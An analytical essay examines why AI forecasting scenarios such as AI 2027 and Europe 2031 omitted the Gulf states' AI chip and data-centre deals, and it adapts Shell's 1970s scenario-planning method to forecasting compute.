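American policy looked unsettled just before the deals. *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, a broader question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, covered controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights during 2025. On 9 May 2025 the forecasters' consensus was a 55% chance of such controls. Four days later BIS said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and by mid-December, with three weeks of the year left, the consensus had fallen to 10%. New controls on China would also have counted, so a forecaster could have predicted new controls while expecting easier terms for the Gulf. Even so, the 55% suggests that a general loosening was not obvious to everyone beforehand.

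### What remained uncertain until May

By 2 April 2025, the Gulf's interest, its money and the dispute over licences were publicly documented. Even the 5 GW figure was public, though only as an ambition. Nobody outside the negotiations could have known whether Washington would agree, when, or on what terms.

People inside the talks were not sure of the outcome either. On 13 May, two days before the ceremony, Fortune reported that OpenAI might announce a data centre in the UAE that week but that talks were still fluid. Under the wider agreement, G42 might be able to buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100 chips. That is around four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed, which fits the rule's limit of 320,000 H100 equivalents for a validated company. A writer in early April could have guessed that Trump would be more generous than Biden, but could not have worked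 out that the limit would rise about fourfold.

G42 itself had been prepared to accept less than the United States later approved. In late 2024 one of its executives told the CSIS researchers that the United States could reasonably keep each new generation of chips to itself for a time, perhaps six months, before exporting it. About a year later the Commerce Department approved GB300s for G42, then among Nvidia's newest chips.

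Gulf officials overestimated how quickly they would get chips. According to Leber and colleagues, the officials expected the Trump administration to help them get the best chips, in numbers that might let G42 and Humain train their own leading models. But G42 waited another six months after the May announcements for its first licence. A prediction in April that the licence dispute would drag on would have been more accurate than the officials' expectations.

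A reader at the time also had to decide which reports to believe. Besides the 5 GW, these included the rumoured cluster in Kuwait, G42's gigawatt project in Kenya, which seems to have stalled since, and a Saudi plan for a $40 billion AI fund. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, a survey from the Riyadh research institute Rasanah that dates from late 2025 or later, still referred only to "reports" of the fund. Someone who believed every Gulf announcement would have been right about the plan for Abu Dhabi but wrong about much else. A complete sceptic would have missed the May deals, but would have guessed fairly accurately how much AI capacity would be running in the Gulf at the end of 2026.

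This uncertainty is a good reason for an April 2025 scenario to omit a 5 GW campus, but a weaker reason to omit the bargaining over chips, which had been public since 2023 and did not depend on anyone finishing a building.

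## Why scenario authors left the Gulf out

The chip dispute, MGX's money and the 5 GW figure were all public by early April 2025, but *AI 2027* mentions none of them. No public statement has come to light in which Kokotajlo or his co-authors explain why, even after the deals of May 2025. They reviewed the 2025 part of the scenario passage by passage in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) without mentioning the Gulf. This is only weak evidence that they thought it unimportant, because the review covered only what was in the scenario.

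Scenario authors have, however, written a good deal about how they chose their actors and numbers, so several explanations can be tested against their own words. More than one may be right.

| Possible explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| They followed whoever trains the best models | Hosts and investors drop out everywhere, unless nobody can replace them |
| They expected American electricity to be enough | They say so, and no company in the story looks for sites abroad |
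| They extended trends in American companies' spending | New buyers are missing from the numbers, and sudden deals between governments from the story |
| They saw AI as a contest between two powers | Compute outside both countries goes unexplained, even when there is a lot of it |
| They kept the story simple on purpose | They say where they simplified |
| They and their reviewers came from a narrow circle | Nobody in the circle knew about the Gulf's plans |
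| They expected export controls to tighten | Refused licences keep chips from the rest of the world |

### Who trains the best models

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a reply to readers who thought the scenario underrated China, gives the clearest account of what makes a country matter. It states that "AI prowess depends on the amount of compute concentrated in a single project". The United States has about five times as much compute as China, but in the scenario it leads by only three to six months because its chips are spread across several companies. The leading American company uses 15 to 20% of the world's compute, while China gathers 10% in one national effort.

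Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that he expects strong returns to scale and thinks small developers will find it very hard to compete with giant data centres.

A finished Abu Dhabi campus would be large enough to qualify. At Dean's ratio of power to compute, it would hold 9.1 million H100e, and a tenth of the world total would give DeepCent 10 million at the end of 2027. But the campus does not meet the concentration requirement, because several American companies would share the machines and no Emirati developer has a leading model. This rule would have excluded the Gulf even if the authors had known the whole plan in advance.

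Most other countries in the story fit the same rule. Britain and the European Union stay in the background, while Taiwan has a part because nobody can quickly replace its chip factories. Russia fits less well, because it lags far behind in AI but still runs propaganda bots that try to sway American opinion, joins the summits and makes threats. Kokotajlo and colleagues were willing to include a country without a leading model when they could think of a role for it, and a Gulf state could have lent money or offered land.

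### Electricity at home

Developers go to the Gulf largely because they can get power there early. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, did not expect American companies to need that power. Their *Why America Wins* says energy is "not a big obstacle by 2027 - 2028". It argues that demand for power follows the supply of chips and that the United States can probably find enough capacity. In *AI 2027*, the country adds more than 5 GW of AI power in 2025 alone, as much as the UAE plans for the entire campus. Dean estimates that AI will use about 3.5% of American generating capacity at the end of 2027.

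Some people disputed this. Mowshowitz collected reactions to the scenario, including one that Dean mentions power without modelling the permits and other legal constraints that slow new capacity. In late 2024, Transformer, a publication about AI, had cited the researcher Konstantin Pilz, who blamed a "power crunch" in the United States for companies' interest in building abroad.

The crunch did not stop American construction. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A commenter on the LessWrong post *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* noted that 5 GW is small beside average American output of about 440 GW, and that existing plants could supply it by running more. That is true for the country as a whole, but a developer needs the power at one site by a certain date. If it has already bought the chips, a year's delay can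 cost it billions.

The authors' national forecast can therefore be right and still miss why a particular company goes abroad. They state the assumption outright, and it removes the main motive for building a Gulf campus, so it explains the omission better than most other explanations.

### What a spending trend can show

Dean based his ownership forecast largely on the spending of five American companies. For example, he expected Microsoft to spend $56 billion on AI servers, 70% of the $80 billion it had announced for 2025.

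His results for the five companies add up to 9.7 million H100e gained in 2025, out of the 11 million he expected manufacturers to produce, leaving 1.3 million for China, Oracle, all other American companies and every other country. The plan that news agencies reported for the UAE a month later came to 1.25 million a year, almost the entire remainder. His method cannot account for a new government-backed buyer because it starts with the biggest American buyers and assigns what is left to everyone else.

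*Why America Wins* also forecasts little change in national shares of advanced AI chips through 2027. It puts the 2024 shares at 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for the rest of the world. A reader asked about how little the US-China ratio changed in a question session on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of co-author Scott Alexander.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their forecast for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for compute, algorithms and test scores. Phenomenal World (2026), a political economy publication, describes Trump's approach to the Gulf as transactional, aimed at both enriching himself and securing markets for American companies. Extrapolating those trends, or past spending on servers, would not have predicted Gulf deals of that kind.

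Extrapolating from trends doesn't explain well why the story itself leaves out the Gulf, though. *AI 2027* contains many sudden government decisions that no trend could have predicted. China nationalises its AI research, the US president shuts down five companies' most advanced projects, and the US and China sign a treaty. The authors wrote these events by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", with help from wargames and expert feedback. They could have asked the same question about Abu Dhabi, but nearly all the decisions that drive the plot come from Washington, Beijing or OpenBrain.

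### A story about two governments

In August 2027 of the story, American companies have 70% of the world's compute and China has 10%. The remaining 20% is twice China's share, yet none of its owners appear in the plot. Some of that 20% may be loose rounding, since *Why America Wins*, by the same authors, puts the rest of the world's share at 10%, and Dean's ownership forecast puts it at only 5%.

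They are far more exact about China. In a note, they estimate that smugglers will obtain about 60,000 GB300 chips for China by mid-2026. For comparison, Washington approved up to 70,000 for G42 and Humain together in November 2025. The two figures may use different units, because the note counts each GB300 as 7.5 H100e. But the authors evidently thought tens of thousands of chips were worth counting when the chips went to one of the two rivals.

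Specialists outside the project used the same framing. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, who had advised Dean on the compute forecast, charted America's 77% share of compute against China's 12%. Scott Alexander still compared only the two countries in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* and put the American advantage at ten to one. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 also start from America's compute advantage over China. Anthropic has taken money from both MGX and QIA, so it almost certainly knew about the Gulf's ambitions when it chose this framing.

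This explanation is hard to separate from the one about the best models. The scenario authors considered only American and Chinese developers to be serious contenders, so both explanations predict the same main characters. Telling them apart would require a case where a third country had a leading model, to see whether the scenario authors included that country.

The two-power framing may also be a reasonable conclusion rather than an oversight. Soliman, who favours the Gulf deals, thinks the region could become a third major centre of compute, but one tied to American companies and a "force multiplier" for the United States. A writer who agreed could count the Gulf's compute as American. *AI 2027* doesn't include it even in that way, since it spreads OpenBrain's campuses across the United States and mentions none abroad.

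### Simplicity, a small circle and export controls

Kokotajlo and colleagues left some things out on purpose, and sometimes they say so. They skip some of OpenBrain's releases for brevity and omit the Chinese AI's exact goals because the details "didn't seem important". They include no such note about the Gulf. Lack of space is not a convincing explanation either, because the scenario includes details as minor as Peter Thiel's flying car.

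Kokotajlo also holds his scenarios to a stricter standard than fiction. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, he recalled an exercise in which many people described a day in someone's future life, while he and others tried to produce "an actual timeline" with dated events. A wish for simplicity may explain why the Middle East, Africa and South America share one sentence, but it explains less well why the Gulf did not get its own, as Russia and Europe did.

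Someone involved in Dean's forecast had very likely heard of the Gulf's plans. Dean thanks only six people for help, which gives the suspicion of a narrow circle some basis, but one of them is Pilz. The Transformer article that cited Pilz described MGX's $100 billion data-centre alliance and a planned $100 billion AI hub in Saudi Arabia, and reported that Altman had discussed building data centres with the UAE. Dean's thanks don't prove that Pilz approved the row for the rest of the world, or that he ever mentioned the Gulf to Dean.

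A milder version is that the circle shared an outlook. The objections that *Why America Wins* answers are about China's talent, electricity and chip industry. But they came from readers of the published scenario, who were evidently thinking about China too, so the outlook was shared well beyond Dean's six advisers.

The explanation based on export controls has the least support. Dean assumed that they would "stay poorly enforced", and the project made the same assumption in *Why America Wins*. In the story, Washington tightens them in August and December 2027, but by then the race is nearly over. Dean cites export controls as a reason the four big Chinese companies lose a little of their share. For the rest of the world, he gives a commercial reason, that larger buyers crowd out the others.

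The Transformer article reported that Altman turned to American sites only after officials in Washington objected to building such important technology in the Middle East. A scenario writer who knew this could have assumed that Washington would keep objecting, though none gives this as a reason for leaving the Gulf out.

The table ranks the explanations from most to least supported. Each explanation's link to the Gulf is an inference, because the scenario authors never state it.

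| Explanation | Support | What the authors state | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Strong | Compute matters when one project concentrates it | That they applied this rule to the Gulf |
| Enough American electricity | Strong | Energy is not a big obstacle by 2027–2028 | That a shortage would have led them to foreign sites |
| Spending trends | Strong for the numbers, weak for the story | Dean's inputs and calculations | That the numbers shaped the choice of events |
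| Two-power framing | Moderate | Steady shares for the United States, China and the rest | That it was a habit and not a conclusion |
| Simplicity | Limited | They left out some other details | That the Gulf was one of them |
| Narrow circle | Weak | The names of six advisers | Any effect on the text |
| Tighter export controls | Contradicted | They expected poor enforcement | That they expected a refusal for the Gulf in particular |

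### Whether the Gulf would change the outcome

A scenario follows one path, so it can fairly leave out whatever wouldn't change that path. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* says the Gulf would make little difference if the supply of advanced American chips were essentially fixed and the big technology companies could afford to buy them all. Chips sent to Abu Dhabi would then be chips that another buyer would have taken, and Gulf money would add little. If the companies can't afford them all, that money "matters a lot more". Gulf sites could also matter more if the United States runs out of electricity.

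*AI 2027* offers another defence for leaving the Gulf out. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains that smarter AI researchers can use the same chips more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Progress can therefore speed up within a few months, before anyone can build new sites.

However, the authors also believe that compute limits research. They calculate that even a thousandfold increase in top research talent would make progress only 25 times faster, because researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If chips are that scarce, even a few per cent of the world's supply gives the country hosting it bargaining power.

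In Marginal Revolution's *The most important decision of the Trump administration?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that the Gulf deals could determine how people ultimately judge Trump's second term, and remarked on how little alarm or enthusiasm they had caused. He had "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here", including his own. His post is a good reason to examine the Gulf's effect, but it does not show that the effect is large.

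The next table compares the Abu Dhabi campus with the two rivals in *AI 2027* at the end of 2027. OpenBrain would have about 50 million H100e after taking over its competitors' chips, and DeepCent about 10 million.

| Stage of the campus | H100e | Relative to OpenBrain | Relative to DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings, 200 MW | 0.29 million | 0.6% | 3% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 1.8 million | 4% | 18% |
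| Whole campus, 5 GW | 9.1 million | 18% | 91% |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia plan to acquire hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and the Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) writes that only the United States and China possess that many. Compared with other countries, the Gulf would therefore rank third in the world. But in AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain alone has 2.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2025.

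### Paying for the leading company

The current web version of the story has OpenBrain losing money in 2026, but Dean's supplement contains a more optimistic forecast. It projects that the leading company will have $14 billion in revenue and $16 billion in computing costs in 2025. Revenue then exceeds costs, by $45 billion to $40 billion in 2026 and $140 billion to $100 billion in 2027. Such a company would need outside money mainly for its own data centres, on which Dean expects it to spend about $90 billion.

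The revenue forecast has held up well so far. In their 2026 review, the authors put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. But OpenAI announced $122 billion of new capital in March 2026, many times the $2 billion gap in Dean's figures for 2025. OpenAI had promised to pay for data centres years ahead, so it needed investors far more than the supplement implies.

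Gulf investors supplied only a small part of that money. If MGX contributed $1.25 billion, it paid for about 62,500 H100e at Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 each, or 1.6% of the 4 million he expects the leading company to use on average that year. Even if MGX gave one company $10 billion, the most it plans to invest in a year, that would buy 500,000 H100e, or 12.5% of the 4 million.

An extra eighth could affect which company leads. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, but its authors' review puts the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. The plot would hardly change, though, because OpenBrain is fictional and could stand for whichever company came first.

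Gulf money would matter more in a financial crisis. In the Astral Codex Ten session, a reader asked what would happen if shareholders forced the big technology companies to cut spending. Gulf rulers don't face that pressure and could tell their funds to keep investing. But MGX's first fund is $49 billion, less than one month's share of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest in 2026, so it might rescue one AI company but could not replace the spending of all four.

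### Taking over computers under American law

In the slower ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. In the racing ending, the government only prepares a plan to do so. The president could order American companies to transfer any chips they owned in Abu Dhabi, although OpenBrain would still need Emirati cooperation to run them.

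Chips that G42 owns would be harder to transfer. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* expected American cloud companies to use G42's chips, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips in the first phase of the campus. Washington could make an American tenant give up its lease, but it would have much less power to make an Emirati owner accept OpenBrain as the next tenant at the same price.

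Even a complete refusal by the UAE would have a limited effect. If OpenBrain's 50% share included the entire 5 GW campus and the UAE withheld all of it, OpenBrain would still have about 41% of the world's compute, or four times as much as DeepCent instead of five. If the share included only the first gigawatt, OpenBrain would lose about 2 percentage points.

G42 may also become easier for Washington to control. Its executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies to keep its exemption from chip licences. After such a sale, the president would be dealing with an American-owned company, though its machines would still be in the UAE.

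### A treaty between two countries

American diplomats in the story consider an AI arms control treaty as early as August 2027, but China's overtures lead nowhere. In the slower ending, the two countries weigh a deal again in December. Their options include pausing AI development, merging their research into one international project and creating an inspection agency. They agree on nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other to comply. A Gulf state could offer to host a joint project, but that would not solve the political problem. The UAE obtained its chips by promising to keep them from China, so Beijing would have little reason to regard it as neutral.

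A Gulf campus would matter most during a pause. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a pause the easiest agreement to verify, because inspectors only have to check that the chips are off. They assume each side would hide a few clusters. They estimate that a cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research roughly 5% as fast, which might be acceptable for a short time.

By the same reasoning, a 1 GW campus in a country that had not joined the pause could do research about 4% as fast as OpenBrain did before the pause, and a 5 GW campus about 18% as fast. The smaller campus would be no worse than the hidden cluster in the example, but the larger one would be a serious gap in the agreement. The UAE would also need a leading model, and since it has not trained one, it would depend on weights that an American company had stored there.

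The treaty the two countries sign in July 2028 leaves more room for exceptions. They don't need to find every chip, as long as a supermajority of the chips on both sides run the new AI that enforces the agreement. So they could begin without the UAE and negotiate over its campus later.

### Attacks on data centres

Kokotajlo and colleagues foresaw drone attacks on data centres, but only as part of a war between the two powers. In the racing ending, the weapons that AI designs for the American military in 2028 include small autonomous drones that spies could smuggle into a country and launch at data centres from a few kilometres away. Iran carried out the first real attack two years earlier, hitting an Amazon site in Dubai with a much simpler drone.

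Data centers in the Gulf would give America's opponents another target. An attack on American machines in Abu Dhabi would probably be less likely to start a nuclear war than an attack on those in Texas, so a government that wanted to slow OpenBrain might attack Abu Dhabi first. Cowen asked whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE would need nuclear weapons to guard such valuable data centers.

An attack there could also make AI a higher priority for the White House, because a Middle Eastern war would no longer be a separate crisis competing for its attention.

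The physical damage would hardly slow OpenBrain. If it lost a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, it would lose at most about 4% of its compute after the takeover. By contrast, a blockade of Taiwan would threaten the source of more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese planners in the story would still have more reason to act against Taiwan than against the Gulf.

### If AI takes longer

The Gulf has little effect on these episodes partly because they happen so soon. AI 2027's authors have since become less confident of its dates. Their 2026 review found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they calculated that the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, instead of taking place during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, expects full automation of coding only in the early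 2030s.

A later date would give the UAE more time to finish its campus, but other countries would keep building too. If the world's compute doubled in both 2028 and 2029, 9.1 million H100e would fall from 9% of the total to just over 2%. More efficient chips would offset only part of that drop.

The delay matters more for the assumption about electricity. *Why America Wins* says that its argument about energy is "only as strong as our timelines", and that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China, which has more power to spare. The same delay would give American companies more time to run short of power at home, and so more reason to build in the Gulf.

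## How a scenario could be built to catch such a development

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell could estimate world demand for oil, but they assumed that the countries with the oil would keep producing it. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed part of Shell's planning group from 1971 to 1981, describes in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (Wack, 1985) how his team came to doubt this assumption. The team studied countries including Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Qatar. A writer of AI scenarios could borrow much of the team's method, though not its conclusion.

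### Shell's oil scenarios

Shell's planning system looked six years ahead and assumed a world of "more of the same". When the company began to experiment with scenarios in 1971, Wack's team first wrote four that varied the obvious unknowns, such as economic growth and the tax that producing governments took on each barrel. Senior managers did not know what to do with them, because the scenarios gave a range of outcomes and no grounds for choosing between them. The managers regularly risked millions of dollars on uncertain wells, but in exploration they had geological theory and similar rock formations to go by.

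The team then compared each oil-owning country's reserves with its government's ability to spend more income usefully. Iran could spend the money, but after about five years it would be pumping oil faster than companies found more. The team therefore expected Iran to stop expanding production and push for higher prices, which Wack writes they would also have done if they were Iranian.

Saudi Arabia had ample oil but would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend. By the oil companies' logic, it would have to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985. The team concluded that the Saudi government could not justify this politically, because inflation would erode the surplus money while oil in the ground kept its value. Abu Dhabi and Kuwait were in the same position, and no country had both ample reserves and a use for all the income they could bring.

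In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In three of them oil ran short around 1975, when the producers' price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other three showed what managers would have to believe to expect enough energy for everyone. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required explorers to find large reserves in every oil region at once. Shell's staff gave each region a 30% chance, so the chance of success in even three independent regions was below 3%. The scenario also required governments to use up their oil for the benefit of foreign consumers. Because it left no spare capacity, it depended on years without a war, a serious accident or an unusual peak in demand.

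Wack's team therefore only had to point out that business as usual depended on there being no war, rather than predict one.

The shortage came in the autumn of 1973, after Arab producers imposed an embargo, and much earlier than the team had assumed. Many managers were not ready. In the months after the 1972 presentation, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the warning. For 1973 his team dropped the optimistic scenarios and added two "phantom" ones, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late. These let Shell measure how much it would regret having prepared too early.

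Wack was writing about his own team's success twelve years afterward, so his account may make the reasoning look tidier than it was. According to a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, the planners had envisioned the turmoil "to some extent", and Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future". Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted predictive accuracy, which is a harder test for a borrowed method than Wack's goal of changing how managers thought.

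### How far the parallel holds

Shell's planners were looking for oil producers with a reason to limit supply. In early 2025 the Gulf states wanted to supply more money, electricity and land for AI, while the US government had a reason to limit supply and could refuse the chips. Anyone who copied Wack's conclusion and expected a Gulf embargo on computing power would have been watching the Gulf governments instead of the US government.

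The Gulf also had much less power over AI than over oil. Wack's team thought that no alternative fuel could be ready before the 1980s, even with a wartime effort, whereas American AI companies could build most of their data centres at home. Withholding computing power also costs the host country more than withholding oil, because idle AI chips become outdated within a few years while oil keeps its value in the ground.

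The two cases do share a cause. In the 1970s, Abu Dhabi had more oil income than it could use at home, and a similar surplus now lets it buy shares in AI companies. Saudi Arabia belonged in the same group in 1972 but has recently been running budget deficits, so a planner who repeated the exercise today would have to group them separately.

### Five steps for AI

Applied to AI, Wack's approach comes down to this:

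1. List the inputs that AI companies need, such as chips, electricity, sites, money and skilled staff.
2. For each input, find out who has more than they need and who can stop others from getting it.
3. Ask what those governments and companies want.
4. Add a branch wherever a bargain between them would move a large quantity.
5. Break up any residual category, such as "rest of the world", that a single deal could double.

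The table takes the first three steps with evidence that was public before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

| Input | Who had a surplus | Who could block it | What the blocker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nobody, since packaging and memory limited supply | US government, through export licences | To keep chips from China and customers loyal to American technology |
| Electricity and sites | UAE, with a projected 5.4 GW to spare in 2030 | Emirati government | American chips and a part in advanced AI |
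| Money | Gulf sovereign funds | The rulers who control them | Income after oil and American protection |
| Leading models and expertise | American AI companies | The companies and the US government | Power and capital for the companies, a lead over China for the government |

A writer who filled in the table would have seen, without any inside knowledge, that a bargain between Washington and Abu Dhabi was possible, but not whether they would reach one.

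The third step needs the most care, because governments fund only a few of the goals they announce. G42's decision to scrap Chinese hardware was good evidence because it was costly. Later statements add detail about how the UAE hopes to use its chips. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati commentator writes that the country wants to produce computing power and rent it to the whole region, and calls this the national bet "most likely to fail". A Middle East Institute analysis likewise finds that Gulf states want to develop and deploy advanced technology as well as invest in it. Governments with these aims will bargain over who owns the chips as well as how many arrive. One branch of the scenario might leave G42 with a fifth of the chips, while another might leave it with half.

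A planner should also ask what each side would do if the talks failed. In the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Soliman warns against underestimating Chinese suppliers, whose technology is cheaper and, for many countries, "good enough". If Washington had refused, the UAE would probably have bought some Chinese equipment and still built data centres, though less capable ones.

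Taking the Gulf states one by one, as Wack did with producers, would also help. Soliman hopes that the Emirati and Saudi programmes will become the foundation of an integrated Gulf computing network, but he warns against waiting for the whole region to agree. A scenario that treated the Gulf as a single actor would assume that this agreement already existed. It would not have helped in July 2026, when the UAE got easier access to chips and Saudi Arabia did not.

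### A worked example for early 2025

The fourth step is to assign probabilities. The ones here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a writer put the chance that Washington would license chips for the UAE at scale at 40%. If it did, the writer saw a 30% chance that developers would have 1 GW running by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance that they would have 200 MW. Without the licences, none of this new capacity would exist.

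The table converts power into H100e at Dean's 550 watts each.

| Branch | Chance | Capacity at the end of 2027 | H100e | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licences at scale | 60% | None | None | None |
| Licences, slow building | 28% | 200 MW | 0.36 million | 0.10 million |
| Licences, fast building | 12% | 1 GW | 1.82 million | 0.22 million |
| Average | | 176 MW | 0.32 million | |

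The average is 0.3% of the 100 million H100e that Dean expected worldwide, and a forecaster who saw only that figure could reasonably treat it as negligible. Even if the chance of licences were 80%, the average would only double, to 0.6%. But more than two thirds of the 0.3% average comes from the 12% branch, in which the UAE has almost six times that amount.

Even with these numbers, a writer who can follow only one path would normally leave the UAE out of the story, because the most likely branch, at 60%, has no large Emirati sites. The exercise would still have recorded what the story omitted and which decision to watch. The May 2025 agreement would have been the first reason to raise the 40% chance. By July 2026, when Washington stopped fixing the quantity for G42 and eight American companies, the licence question was mostly settled, at least until the following April. Raising the 40%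 to 100% gives an average of 440 MW, or 0.8 million H100e.

From then on, the main uncertainty was how fast developers could build. The first 200 MW was still being commissioned in December 2026, so the middle branch looks closest to reality so far. This doesn't validate the example, because numbers picked afterwards can be made to fit. But it does suggest that a late campus deserved its own branch, much like Shell's phantom scenarios. A company that had planned to rent a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi in 2027 could have used that branch to estimate what the delay would cost.

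The example leaves out another condition of the fast branch, which is peace near the site. The three-miracles scenario likewise depended on peace near the oil fields. An attack could destroy finished buildings or scare off tenants, so a scenario needs a branch for one even if the licences arrive. The programme could still continue in that branch. After the 2026 attacks, the researcher Joseph Jarnecki argued in RUSI's *Iran and the Middle East* that the incentives to build in the Gulf "remain for now".

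The fifth step is simpler because it needs no probabilities. Dean's "rest of the world" row held 5 million H100e at the end of 2027. At 550 watts each, a single deal would have to bring 2.75 GW to double it. The 5 GW that G42's executives had mentioned by January 2025 exceeds that threshold, while the rumoured cluster in Kuwait, the Kenyan project and the campus planned for France fall short at around 1 GW each. The rule would therefore have singled out the UAE and excluded two projects that have come to little. It would have relied on an ambition with no date attached, but adding a spreadsheet row takes almost no work, so little would be lost if the ambition failed.

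### Europe 2031

Scenario writers who started after May 2025 could draw on news of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. *Europe 2031* is an 18,000-word story about a French official in Brussels and a German founder in California who watch Europe lose its say over AI. It came out on 11 June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. By then the campus plan was a year old, and Iran had attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf three months earlier.

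The compute forecast behind the story includes the Gulf in the 11% share it gives to all countries outside the United States, China and Europe. Europe 2031 expects a world total of about 373 GW in 2031, so that share would be 41 GW. Announced sites in six of these countries add up to nearly 24 GW. If developers finished the UAE's 5 GW and the three Saudi projects, the combined 8.5 GW would make up a fifth of the 41 GW.

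Under the doubling rule, the Gulf can stay in a shared row in this forecast. The planned Emirati campus would have nearly tripled Dean's row for 2027, but it adds only about an eighth to the 41 GW row here. The proportion is smaller because this forecast runs four years longer and includes a great deal of construction in the rest of the world during that time.

The row still doesn't show who acts. In an alternative version where Europe triples its share to 15%, some chips that would have gone to the UAE or Saudi Arabia go to Europe instead, and neither Gulf government responds. Yet Abu Dhabi is already helping to build Europe's capacity through MGX's part in the French campus. The forecast gives France 37% of Europe's computing power in 2031, or nearly 8 GW. If that figure includes the campus, as one based on a database of announced sites should, MGX has a share in up to 3 GW of it. A ruler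 who lost chips to France could ask for some of that computing power or invest elsewhere.

No Gulf state appears in the story itself, which Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) tell month by month until March 2031. Several episodes have an obvious place for one. In 2030 the leading American AI company buys up struggling European manufacturers with help from unnamed "friendly" investment funds. A few months later southern Europe can no longer borrow cheaply, and Chinese state-backed funds lend to Portugal, Greece and Spain. Anyone who asked who else had money to invest or lend would have thought of Abu Dhabi. A Gulf loan would give those countries a lender that was neither American nor Chinese, and might weaken China's influence over them.

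An earlier episode is less clear. In April 2029 Washington rations foreign access to the best American models. Close allies such as Japan and the Netherlands keep unlimited access, while about 100 other countries, including most of Europe, share at most a quarter of each company's capacity. The Gulf states are not among the named allies. A Gulf government might try to bargain for better treatment with its data centres, but Europe hosts about 12 GW by then and gets no exemption. By the story's logic, 5 GW would not be enough for the UAE. In reality, the UAE improved its standing with Washington a month after the story came out, but it had offered much more than data centres.

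The story does mention the war in the Gulf. American and Israeli forces bomb Iran in February 2026, oil prices rise, and Trump threatens to leave NATO unless allies send ships to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. These events are there to explain why European leaders had no time for AI policy. Juijn and colleagues also include attacks on data centres, but by angry citizens who set fire to them. The danger of war between states concerns Taiwan. The compute forecast says that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe may face "higher execution risk", but does not mention missiles.

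The recommendations leave the Gulf out as well. In the English summary, Europe 2031 proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a coalition of "aligned AI middle powers" with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each of these countries has something the AI industry needs, but so does the UAE, which may be excluded because it isn't considered "aligned". The UAE also needs Washington's approval to get its chips, so it would be of little use to a coalition meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

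Much of the Gulf's omission is a matter of purpose. *Europe 2031* (2026) states in its introduction that it deliberately focuses almost entirely on European sovereignty and that its storyline is not a prediction. Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, still finds the choice of story "a bit arbitrary". *Europe 2031* is also weak evidence that independent writers consider the Gulf unimportant, because it names *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, thanks Kokotajlo and his team, and bases much of its compute forecast on Dean's.

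### The AI Futures Project's next scenario

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) changed their aim with *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July. They call it a recommendation, describing what should happen rather than what will. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The short announcement mentions no other government, but that is poor evidence about the scenario itself. Whether a Gulf state acts in it has not been checked.

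A campus outside the agreement would be a larger problem during a ten-year delay than during a short pause, because the UAE would have time to finish its site and other hosts would have time to start theirs. The plan therefore needs either the hosts' consent or a way to deny them new chips and models. A scenario that covers this would have to show at least one host government making a decision, even if only in a paragraph.

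### What the extra actors cost

Each added bargain multiplies the number of possible endings to write, and five independent yes-or-no decisions produce 32. Wack met this problem in his first experiment, at Shell's French company, where two uncertainties with two outcomes each gave four scenarios. Writing all four in as much detail as a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the planners' workload. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, so it could hardly write several alternatives at the same length.

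Large sets of scenarios are also hard on readers. Wack later judged that the six scenarios of 1972 were "far too many". In his second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), he recalls a futurist's presentation of another set of six, which he found beautifully written but "impenetrable". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts such sets with Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which follows AI along a single path. *AI 2027* makes the same choice, which explains much of its appeal, because a reader can check a dated event more easily than a range of possibilities.

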